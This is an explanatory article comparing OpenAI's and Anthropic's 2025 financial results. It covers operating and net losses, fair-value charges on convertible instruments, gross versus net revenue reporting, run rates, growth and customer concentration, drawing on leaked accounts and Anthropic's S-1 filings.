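# OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 financial results compared

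## The two sets of accounts and how to read them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are San Francisco companies that build large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. Both grew quickly in 2025 and both lost a great deal of money. OpenAI's results for that year came out in June 2026, when a journalist reported on a leaked set of its audited accounts. Anthropic published its own four months later, in the prospectus for its share offering. The headline figures are:

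| 2025, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 | 4.6 |
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| Net loss | 60.35 (38.53 attributable to the company) | 41.97 |

The widely quoted "$21 billion loss" is OpenAI's operating loss, not its net loss. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) uses this figure, while other outlets led with the $38.5 billion net loss from the same accounts. Comparing the $21 billion with Anthropic's net loss of almost $42 billion wrongly suggests that Anthropic lost twice as much. OpenAI's operating loss was about 2.6 times Anthropic's.

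OpenAI built its business on a consumer product, ChatGPT, which has more than 900 million weekly users by the company's own count (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). Most of them use the free version. Revenue comes from people and businesses that subscribe, and from developers who pay to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers. In a funding announcement early in 2026, it said business customers usually start with the API, through which their software calls the model directly; Claude Code, a programming agent; or Claude for Work. Most customers pay by the amount they use, and these usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025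 revenue (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

### From revenue to net loss

An income statement starts with what a company earned over a period and subtracts one group of costs after another until it reaches the profit or loss left for the owners. OpenAI's accounts ran as follows, according to Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*:

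| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| **Operating loss** | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Financing and fair-value items, net cost | 0.06 | 39.43 |
| **Net loss** | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Part of the loss that falls on other holders | 3.74 | 21.82 |
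| **Net loss attributable to the company** | 5.09 | 38.53 |

(The financing line is simply the gap between the operating loss and the net loss. The $21.82 billion adds together two deductions that Zitron listed separately.)

Revenue is what a company earns from customers for services it delivers in a period, whether or not they have paid yet. When a sale goes through a partner, such as a cloud provider, a company may report the customer's full payment (gross reporting) or only what is left after the partner's share (net reporting), so two firms with identical sales can report different revenue. A run rate, by contrast, scales the revenue of a recent short period up to a year. In June, *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) had to compare the leaked accounts with an Anthropic run rate of around $47 billion, which was more than ten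 times Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025.

OpenAI sorts its operating costs by purpose, into cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and general and administrative costs. Cost of revenue is the cost of serving existing customers. At an AI company much of it is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services used to train and run models. Research and development normally covers the cost of making new models, including training compute and researchers' pay. General and administrative costs include management, lawyers and accountants. Anthropic sorts much of its spending by type. The lines Franzen took from its prospectus include compute and infrastructure, personnel, and sales, marketing and partnerships. Anthropic has no line that corresponds exactly to OpenAI's research and development.

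Revenue minus all of these costs gives the operating loss, which is the result of running the business before financing items and changes in the value of financial instruments. In 2025 Anthropic had $4.6 billion of revenue and $12.65 billion of operating expenses. The difference is the $8.06 billion operating loss in the headline table, allowing for rounding.

Operating costs include stock-based compensation, which is pay given to staff in shares. It is a real cost to existing owners because it shrinks their stake, but it uses no cash when the company books it. Anthropic also publishes its own measure, adjusted operating income, which leaves out stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. For the first half of 2026, Franzen reported that these exclusions turned an operating loss of $693 million into adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, so the two items came to roughly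 $2.3 billion. OpenAI's leaked figures contain no equivalent measure, so Anthropic's adjusted operating income is not comparable with OpenAI's operating loss.

Interest and other financing items appear below the operating line. In 2025 the fair-value charge outweighed everything else at both companies. A young company often raises money through instruments that can turn into shares later, such as convertible notes. If the company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it may have to hand over, and accounting rules can require it to book the increase as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. The charge was $41.55 billion at OpenAI and about $34 billion at Anthropic, so each company's reported loss grew because investors valued it more highly. The same instruments also complicate valuations. A fully diluted valuation multiplies the share price by the number of shares that would exist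 if every option and convertible instrument became shares.

Net loss is what remains after every item, including those charges. It includes the whole loss of each subsidiary the parent company controls, even where outsiders own part of that subsidiary. OpenAI's accounts then subtract the outsiders' portion to give the net loss attributable to the company. For 2025, OpenAI assigned $17.87 billion of the loss to "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion to "redeemable noncontrolling interests", which reduced it from $60.35 billion to $38.53 billion.

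Short press accounts tended to skip this step. Tolomia, for instance, used the $41.55 billion charge to explain the difference between the $20.92 billion operating loss and the $38.5 billion net loss, but those numbers do not add up until the outside holders' portion is subtracted. The apparent growth in losses also depends on which line is compared. Zitron's "nearly 8X" compares the attributable losses of 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's operating loss grew about 2.4 times.

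An income statement includes costs that use no cash, and it spreads the price of equipment over several years even if the company pays upfront. Losses can therefore differ greatly from cash flow. In an extreme case, Franzen reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 while its operations generated $3.93 billion of cash. Analysts also look at cash burn, the cash a company spends beyond what it receives in a period. A burn figure means little unless it is clear whether it includes investment in equipment. Compute commitments are future payments for computing capacity that a company has contracted to make or says it expects to make. Most of them reach the income statement only as the company uses the capacity.

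### The leak of OpenAI's accounts

Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry's finances who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, published the figures in mid-June 2026. He wrote that he had viewed audited financial documents and that the Financial Times had independently verified them. His report gave income-statement lines for 2024 and 2025. Garfinkle, writing in Fortune on 17 June, credited the numbers to both Zitron and the Financial Times. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Tolomia.

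The Financial Times's check matters because Zitron is not a neutral party, as he says himself, and he called OpenAI's condition "deeply concerning" in the same article. Verification by a second newsroom makes a forgery or a misreading much less likely, though it is not a second audit. The figures are also consistent with one another, since the four cost groups for 2025 sum to $33.98 billion against a reported total of $34 billion, and each later subtraction is correct to within rounding. This is reasonable evidence that Zitron copied the figures correctly, but it doesn't show how OpenAI arrived at them.

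Garfinkle was more reserved, writing that she instinctively withholds judgement on leaked figures she has not seen for herself. She expected a share offering to bring out the final figures within months. That was reasonable at the time, since OpenAI confidentially submitted its own draft registration for a public offering within days of the leak. But by August, OpenAI was looking at a listing in 2027, according to *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it*, a Bloomberg story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

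Neither Zitron nor the Financial Times published the documents, so readers have OpenAI's totals without most of the notes that accompany audited statements. This is the largest gap on OpenAI's side. In such notes, a company explains when it counts a sale as revenue, how it treats a partner's share, how it valued its convertible instruments, and who holds stakes in its subsidiaries.

Because the accounts came without notes, Zitron could not be sure what some figures meant. He reported that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. He wrote that the research payment, the largest single payment in the leak, "most likely" went on training models. That is a sensible guess, since Microsoft supplies OpenAI with cloud computing, but it is unconfirmed. Zitron also said it was unclear what the portion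 of the 2024 loss assigned to outside holders meant, and he declined to speculate. The general accounting rule explains why this item exists, but only OpenAI's notes could explain its size.

### Anthropic's disclosures, from draft to filing

Anthropic's figures came out in stages. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. An S-1 is the registration statement, including the prospectus, that a company files before selling shares to the public. Confidential submission lets SEC staff review and comment on a draft before the company makes it public. The company must then file publicly at least 15 days before it begins marketing the shares to investors.

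Bloomberg News had already obtained documents in August that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors. Fortune (2026), which carried the story, reported preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $4.73 billion for the first. A Bloomberg story in the Philadelphia Inquirer later that month added a 2025 net loss of almost $42 billion, compared with about $8.3 billion in 2024.

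On 28 September Reuters published the first full outline of Anthropic's 2025 results, based on a draft of the prospectus that its journalist Echo Wang had reviewed. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, operating expenses of $12.65 billion, an operating loss of $8.06 billion (up from $2.98 billion in 2024) and a net loss of $42 billion. Almazora gave the same numbers a few hours earlier. Both relied on Reuters, and Dina noted that The Next Web had not seen the draft, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures, which all rest on Wang's reading of the draft.

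Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It ran to more than 300 pages, about 94 of them on risk factors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The price range and the number of shares were blank, as is normal at that stage. The total of the company's compute commitments was also missing, with only "more than $" written where the figure should have been, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

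A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced the six-month accounts for 2026 with nine-month accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported about $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter, slower growth and a return to an operating loss. The amendment also filled in the commitments total, approximately $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic filed Amendment No. 3 on 17 November. The SEC declared the registration statement effective the next day, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and trading began on 19 November.

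The early figures closely matched the public filing. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) cites 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and a net loss of $41.97 billion from the filing, in line with both Bloomberg and Reuters. Rijo's second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion and Bloomberg's first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion add up to $16.285 billion, compared with $16.286 billion for the half-year in the S-1. Bloomberg's documents also described second-quarter adjusted operating income as positive, and Nolan found an adjusted margin of 19% for that quarter in the S-1.

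The 2025 operating loss of $8.06 billion is slightly less certain, because it comes from Reuters's account of the draft. The figure in the public filing is unlikely to be very different. Revenue and net loss were the same in both versions to within rounding, so any change in operating costs would have to be offset by a change in the financing items.

Forward-looking figures did change. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud was at least $111.1 billion in the draft that Reuters saw, $114.5 billion in the October filing and about $121.3 billion in the November amendment. Nothing suggests an error. Anthropic kept signing contracts while its prospectus was under review, so commitment figures are best cited with a date and from the latest version.

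### What an audit and an S-1 each add

In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements. It tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and other counterparties, and challenges management's estimates. It then gives an opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules the company follows. "Material" means large enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. An audit provides only reasonable assurance, so it can miss misstatements, particularly those from carefully hidden fraud.

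An auditor also doesn't assess whether the business is good or whether its accounts are comparable with a competitor's. Accounting rules leave room for judgement. One company can report revenue gross and another net, and both can receive clean opinions if their contracts with partners differ. The fair-value charges depend on estimates of what convertible instruments in a private company were worth on a given date. The auditor checks whether such an estimate is reasonable, not whether another company would have reached the same one. The audits of both companies' 2025 accounts are therefore good evidence that each set is sound given that company's accounting choices, but weaker evidence that the two sets can be compared line by line.

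An S-1 adds legal exposure under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. People who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact when it took effect. The company has almost no defence, even for an honest mistake. Its directors and underwriting banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, and the audit firm has the same defence for the statements it audited. This gave Anthropic's 22 underwriters a financial reason to check the numbers before their names went on the cover.

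SEC staff review Anthropic's prospectus and can demand changes, but its cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

An S-1 must contain audited annual statements, so Anthropic's 2025 figures are audited, and the company is legally liable for them. Rijo notes that its 2026 quarterly statements are unaudited, though the company is still liable for them. Zitron and the Financial Times report that OpenAI's 2025 figures were audited, but no registration statement in force covers them. Ordinary fraud law covers what OpenAI tells its private investors, but members of the public who read the leaked totals have no claim if those totals turn out to be incomplete.

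In June Garfinkle wrote that Anthropic's losses and expenses were "distinctly unknown" while OpenAI's were in the newspapers. Anthropic's accounts are now the easier of the two to check. Its filing is in the SEC's public database, where anyone can read how it recognises revenue and how it valued its convertible notes, and compare one amendment with the next. For OpenAI, readers can confirm that the reported figures add up and look for traces of the same transactions in the published accounts of partners such as Microsoft. They can't check the accounting behind those figures until OpenAI files publicly, and by then it may have regrouped some of its 2025 costs, as companies often do when they prepare a prospectus.

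## Putting revenue on one basis and measuring growth

OpenAI reported revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025 and Anthropic reported $4.585 billion, which makes OpenAI's revenue about 2.9 times Anthropic's. Press coverage often distorts this comparison by presenting a run rate as revenue for the year. The two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently, but for 2025 that difference distorts the comparison far less than mistaking a run rate for annual revenue.

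### Recognised revenue and run rates

Audited accounts show recognised revenue, which a company records as it delivers its service. If a customer pays for a year of Claude in October, Anthropic receives the full year's cash upfront but has recognised only about three months of revenue by the end of December. When a customer pays by usage, Anthropic recognises the revenue as the usage happens.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to an unnamed person cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews and quoted in Willison (2026). The S-1 uses the same definition, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For example, hypothetical usage sales of $550 million in 28 days and subscription income of $150 million in a month would give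 $7.15 billion plus $1.8 billion, a run rate of $8.95 billion.

Anthropic's actual run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private technology companies. That is nearly double the $4.585 billion in revenue it earned during the year. Both numbers can be right because Anthropic was selling far more in December than in January. Its revenue averaged about $382 million a month in 2025, while a $9 billion run rate implies about $750 million a month. The two measures would be equal at a company with flat sales, and the gap between them widens as growth gets faster.

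Comparing Anthropic's $9 billion run rate with OpenAI's $13.07 billion of recognised revenue makes OpenAI look only 1.5 times as large as Anthropic. The run rate also overstates Anthropic's growth, because dividing it by 2024 revenue of $386 million gives a 23-fold increase, about twice the true figure.

Mixing up revenue measures can also hide growth. The State of AI, a website aimed at business readers, wrote that Anthropic's run rate reached roughly $47 billion in spring 2026, "up from around $10 billion in annual revenue a year earlier". Anthropic had not earned $10 billion in any year by then. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, an annual pace of about $3.1 billion, so the $10 billion is probably a rounded run rate from around the end of 2025. Anthropic grew about fifteenfold from its actual pace a year earlier, while the $10 billion figure implies less than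 fivefold growth.

Even careful sources sometimes present run rates as revenue. The summary box in Sacra's profile lists Anthropic's 2026 revenue as $80 billion, but according to the text below it, this is an estimated run rate for the end of October. Recognised revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. The box also gives growth of 800% for 2025, while recognised revenue grew by about 1,090%, so Sacra was probably comparing run rates there too.

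Comparing the two companies' run rates is valid if the dates match, and a run rate is more current than an annual total. But it is based on about four weeks of sales, so one large customer or a product launch can raise it, and it is not part of the audited statements. Both companies have full-year recognised revenue for 2025, so run rates are unnecessary for comparing that year.

### Gross and net reporting

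Suppose a bank pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider's marketplace. The provider keeps $25 and passes $75 to the company that made the model. (The sale and the split are invented.) The AI company can record this in two ways:

| Invented $100 sale | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Cloud provider's fee, as an expense | $25 | – |
| Left to cover all other costs | $75 | $75 |

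The bank pays the same amount under both methods, and the AI company receives the same cash. The choice of method changes revenue and expenses by equal amounts, so the operating loss in dollars stays the same, but any ratio that includes revenue changes. A company that loses $150 on this sale after its other costs loses $1.50 per dollar of revenue on the gross basis and $2.00 on the net basis.

Anthropic reports revenue on a gross basis. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's S-1 counts the customer's full payment as revenue and treats the fees that cloud marketplaces keep as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, which cites The Information.

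Under US accounting rules, the method depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls the service is the principal and reports revenue gross, while one that only arranges for someone else to provide it is an agent and reports revenue net. Signs of control include responsibility for making the service work and freedom to set its price.

Anthropic regards itself as the principal in its cloud sales because it makes the model that the customer wants. On this view, the marketplace only takes a commission. OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate. There is a reasonable case for this too, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own Azure brand and runs them in its own data centres. That makes Microsoft look like the seller and OpenAI like a supplier that collects a royalty.

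Anthropic's own cloud sales look rather similar from the customer's side, which poses a difficulty for Anthropic. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can use its existing Amazon contract and pay Amazon. Whether Anthropic still controls the service depends on contract terms that outsiders mostly cannot see. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the SEC. SEC staff let Anthropic's registration take effect in November, so they evidently did not consider its accounting treatment a reason to block the offering, but that does not amount to a finding that OpenAI should do the same.

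The effect on Anthropic's revenue seems to be modest. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would reduce the total by about 6 to 10%. Applied to 2025, that range gives:

| Anthropic, 2025 | As reported | 6% lower | 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 4.585 | 4.31 | 4.13 |
| OpenAI's revenue as a multiple of it | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

This is only an illustration, because the estimate dates from mid-2026, when Anthropic's run rate was around $65 billion. The size of the reduction depends on how much of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces and how much of each sale the marketplaces keep. With a 25% fee, for instance, a reduction of 6 to 10% would mean that 24 to 40% of revenue came through marketplaces.

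That share could have been lower or higher in 2025. Microsoft began offering Claude on its Foundry platform only in November, which suggests fewer marketplace sales. But Claude Code, which brings many customers to Anthropic directly, launched only in February and took time to grow, so marketplaces may have supplied more of the total early in the year. The estimate also comes from one unnamed person, whose stake in the number is unknown. Still, only a large error would change the comparison much. A reduction of 20%, twice the top of the range, would leave Anthropic with $3.7 billion and make OpenAI's revenue 3.6 times as large.

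It is also possible to move OpenAI onto the gross basis, with more guesswork. Zitron reported that Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. Suppose that all of it was OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models. If that share was half of each sale, customers paid Microsoft about $0.6 billion, and gross reporting would lift OpenAI's revenue to about $13.4 billion, or 2.9 times Anthropic's reported figure. If it was a fifth, they paid about $1.5 billion, and the result is $14.3 billion, or 3.1 times. (Both shares are invented, and the leaked figures do not show what the payment was for.)

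With both companies on the net basis, OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 3.0 to 3.2 times Anthropic's. The ratio is therefore roughly three on either basis, close to what the reported totals imply. The adjustment widens the gap for 2025, but it narrowed the gap in Axios's comparison because Axios used mid-2026 run rates, on which Anthropic was already ahead.

### Growth from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic's S-1 gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $386 million for 2024, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. With OpenAI's figures from the leaked accounts, the comparison is:

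| Recognised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, $ billion | 3.70 | 0.386 |
| 2025, $ billion | 13.07 | 4.585 |
| 2025 as a multiple of 2024 | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| Revenue added, $ billion | 9.37 | 4.20 |

Anthropic's growth multiple was more than three times OpenAI's, but OpenAI added more than twice as much revenue in dollars. Articles that give only one of these comparisons tend to mislead.

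A large growth multiple is much easier to reach from a small base. To double its revenue in 2025, Anthropic needed to add $386 million, while OpenAI needed to add $3.7 billion. If Anthropic had added $9.37 billion, as OpenAI did, its revenue would have grown about 25-fold. OpenAI's revenue would have grown 2.1-fold if it had added only Anthropic's $4.20 billion. A single large contract can also change the multiple much more at a company with $386 million of sales than at one ten times the size.

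The multiple is still informative because the small base only partly explains Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 9.4-fold from 2023 to 2024, then 11.9-fold from 2024 to 2025, when the base was more than nine times as large. If the small base had been the main reason for the growth, the multiple should have fallen. Anthropic also kept growing after it reached a size comparable to OpenAI's in 2024. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

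The gap between the companies also depends on the measure. OpenAI had 9.6 times Anthropic's revenue in 2024 and 2.9 times in 2025, but its lead in dollars grew from $3.3 billion to $8.5 billion. The dollar figures are more useful to a supplier or investor who wants to know which company brought in more new business during 2025, while growth multiples are more useful for judging whether Anthropic might catch up, provided they persist. If both companies had repeated their 2025 growth multiples in 2026, Anthropic's revenue would have been about $54 billion and OpenAI's about $46 billion.

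Gross reporting has little effect on Anthropic's measured growth. If net reporting removed the same percentage from both years, the multiple would not change. Even if it removed 10% from one year and 6% from the other, growth would be 11.4-fold or 12.4-fold, depending on which year had the larger reduction.

### Growth within 2025

A calendar-year total combines January's sales with December's, which were very different at both companies. Splitting the year into shorter periods shows more of how sales changed.

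OpenAI's first-half revenue was about $4.3 billion, The Information reported in autumn 2025 from the company's disclosures to shareholders. That was already about 16% more than in all of 2024. Anthropic's S-1 gives $1.163 billion for the same six months. Subtracting from the annual totals gives the second half:

| 2025 revenue, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 4.3 | 1.16 |
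| Second half | 8.8 | 3.42 |
| Second half as a multiple of first | 2.0 | 2.9 |

OpenAI's second-half figure is less certain because it was calculated by subtracting a rounded first-half number in a press report from an audited full-year total. Any error in the first-half number causes an equal and opposite error in the second-half figure, but an error of $100 million would barely change the multiple.

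OpenAI's revenue doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second, and Anthropic's almost tripled. The ratio of OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's therefore fell from 3.7 in the first half to 2.6 in the second. The annual ratio of 2.9 understates OpenAI's lead at the start of the year and overstates it at the end.

Anthropic's revenue can also be broken down by quarter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $787 million in the second. The amended S-1 added a figure for the first nine months, which Sacra gives as $2.545 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves $1.382 billion for the third quarter, and subtracting the nine-month figure from full-year revenue leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth. Cape Fear Advisors gives revenue for the last quarter of 2024, taken from the original filing.

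| Anthropic | Revenue, $ million | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 197 | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | 376 | 91% | 179 |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 109% | 411 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 76% | 595 |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040 | 48% | 658 |

The fourth quarter supplied 44% of the year's revenue. Revenue grew 48% that quarter, or about 14% a month. At that steady pace, December would have brought in roughly $770 million of the quarter's $2.04 billion. That is $9.2 billion annualized, so the reported year-end run rate of about $9 billion fits the later accounts well.

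Anthropic's revenue rose by more dollars in each quarter than in the one before, but its percentage growth fell from the second quarter onwards. The second half of 2025 could therefore accurately be called either an acceleration or a slowdown. The year-on-year figures are weak evidence of a slowdown, because fourth-quarter revenue was 10.4 times that of the same quarter in 2024, while full-year revenue was 11.9 times the 2024 total.

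Extrapolating that decline would have been a mistake, at least at first, because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that it expects its growth rate to decline over time and to fluctuate. Four quarterly growth rates are a very short record for estimating a trend, and OpenAI's record is even shorter because its leaked accounts give only annual totals.

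### Revenue from investors and large customers

Two companies with equal revenue can differ in how reliable that revenue is. A sale is stronger evidence of demand if the buyer has no other tie to the seller, and more likely to recur if the buyer has committed to future purchases or would find it hard to leave. Doubts about OpenAI's 2025 revenue are mostly about its other ties to buyers, while doubts about Anthropic's are mostly about whether a few large buyers will stay.

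Zitron reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, in addition to the $303 million from Microsoft. Both own stakes in OpenAI. Together the payments come to $1.17 billion, which an earlier essay by Cape Fear Advisors put at about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. The 9% figure assumes that OpenAI recognised all of the money as revenue in 2025, which is likely but not certain, since an advance payment, for example, would count as revenue only later.

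An investor that is also a customer has an extra reason to buy, because higher sales can raise the company's valuation and the value of the investor's stake. In the worst case, part of the money invested in a company comes back to it as revenue, and the sales show little about outside demand. Nothing in the leaked figures shows that this happened at OpenAI. SoftBank announced in February 2025 that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its group, and a conglomerate of that size has many employees who could use them. Microsoft's payment may largely reflect what its own customers bought.

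Discarding the $1.17 billion is therefore too strict, but it gives a useful lower bound on growth. OpenAI would still have earned $11.9 billion in 2025, 3.2 times its total revenue for 2024. The growth rate without these investors would be a little higher, because they probably paid something in 2024 as well. Payments from investors contributed to OpenAI's growth in 2025 but were not its main cause.

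Anthropic's two largest customers accounted for a similar sum but a much larger share of revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that each supplied 12% of 2025 revenue, or about $550 million each and $1.1 billion together. The prospectus does not name them. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

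Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor, an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, according to a report in The Information that 程 cites. The guess is plausible because both products offer Claude to programmers and coding is Claude's strongest market, but it is unconfirmed. According to the same report, the top two customers accounted for about $1.2 billion of revenue when Anthropic's run rate was around $4 billion, or 30%. If these are the same two customers, their share was already falling by the end of the year.

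If the guess is right, the 24% figure understates the risk. Both products let users choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google, so their demand for Claude could shift quickly after a rival's release or a price cut. Anthropic also competes with them through Claude Code. Sacra notes that Cursor has since built its own model on an open-weight system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This gives Cursor another way to buy less from Anthropic.

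Contracts offer Anthropic limited protection. Dina reported that many of its largest customers had no long-term agreement and could cut their spending or stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that many contracts let customers reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. With usage-based pricing, Anthropic's revenue rises without a new negotiation when customers want more, but falls just as fast when they want less. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Most of OpenAI's individual subscribers can also cancel from one month to the next, but no single subscriber matters to its revenue.

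Anthropic's two largest customers accounted for 24% of its 2025 revenue, and without them it would have had about $3.5 billion. SoftBank and Microsoft accounted for 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. According to Sacra, no customer exceeded 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about 25%. Rapid growth in revenue from other customers can reduce concentration even if the large ones keep spending more.

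Some of Anthropic's revenue is also tied to its investors, though these ties are harder to measure. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and resell Claude through their cloud services, as Rijo points out. The money from a resale usually comes from an outside business that wanted Claude, so it is better evidence of demand than a purchase by the investor itself. But Amazon and Google sell competing models on the same platforms, and they can influence which ones their customers see first.

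Gross reporting makes this dependence less visible. A company that considers itself the principal in a sale treats the end buyer, rather than the marketplace, as its customer. Thousands of businesses might buy Claude through Amazon without any of them approaching 10% of Anthropic's revenue. Amazon would then not appear in the disclosure of large customers, however much revenue came through it. The customer figures for 2025 therefore measure how much Anthropic relied on a few buyers, but may reveal very little about its reliance on marketplaces such as Amazon's.

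## Choosing which loss to compare

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost more in 2025 depends on which measure of loss is used. OpenAI's operating loss was 2.6 times Anthropic's. Its total net loss, including the share attributed to outside investors in its subsidiaries, was 1.4 times Anthropic's. Without that share, the net loss attributable to OpenAI itself was about 8% smaller than Anthropic's.

| Loss, $ billion | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | Anthropic 2024 | Anthropic 2025 |
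|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.98 | 8.06 |
| Whole net loss | 8.84 | 60.35 | about 8.3 | 41.97 |
| Net loss attributable to the company | 5.09 | 38.53 | about 8.3 | 41.97 |

(Press accounts of Anthropic's results mention no deduction for outside holders, so its net loss appears in both of the lower rows.)

The pattern was similar in 2024, when OpenAI's operating loss was 2.9 times Anthropic's but its attributable loss was smaller. Operating loss is the better measure for comparing the two businesses. The net losses depend heavily on fair-value charges, and OpenAI's attributable loss also depends on how its accounts divide the loss among holders. Neither factor has much to do with what it cost either company to build and sell its models.

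### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

A hypothetical example shows how a fair-value charge arises. A company has 100 million shares worth $10 each and raises $100 million by selling a convertible note, which lets the lender later take either repayment or 10 million shares. The company carries the note at fair value, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for it on the date of the accounts.

1. On the day of the sale, the company receives $100 million in cash and records a debt of $100 million. The 10 million shares are worth the same amount, so it books no gain or loss.
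2. A year later, each share is worth $30. The lender could exchange the note for shares worth $300 million, so the note is now worth about $300 million.
3. The company raises the recorded debt to $300 million and books the extra $200 million as a loss. It pays nobody anything.
4. The lender takes the shares. The $300 million debt disappears from the accounts, the owners' equity rises by $300 million, and the company has nothing left to revalue.

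If the share price had dropped from $30 to $20 before the lender converted, the recorded debt would have fallen to $200 million. The company would have booked a $100 million gain, so its worse prospects would have improved its reported result.

The company could instead have sold 10 million ordinary shares at $10. It would have received the same cash and ended up with the same number of shares, but it would have reported no charge, because companies do not revalue their own ordinary shares. Either way, the existing owners gave up shares now worth $300 million for $100 million in cash. The company reports a loss only because it used a note, which is a good reason to leave the charge out when comparing companies that raised money in different ways.

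At Anthropic, the charge for 2025 was about $34 billion. The company's valuation roughly tripled between its March and September funding rounds that year, from $61.5 billion to $183 billion, and the financing that could turn into shares also gained value. Anthropic's net loss exceeded its operating loss by $33.9 billion, so the charge explains nearly all of the difference. In 2024 the gap was about $5.3 billion, based on the operating loss that Dina relayed from Reuters and the net loss in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Revaluations probably explain most of that gap too, but neither article breaks it down.

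Some of Anthropic's investors recorded the same rise in value as a profit. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its preferred stock in Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors argues that Anthropic's own statement includes the opposite entry. That is true of a convertible note that both sides carry at fair value, but not necessarily of preferred stock, which an issuer often treats as equity and doesn't revalue. Amazon's gains therefore show why such charges arise, but they can't be used to calculate Anthropic's charges.

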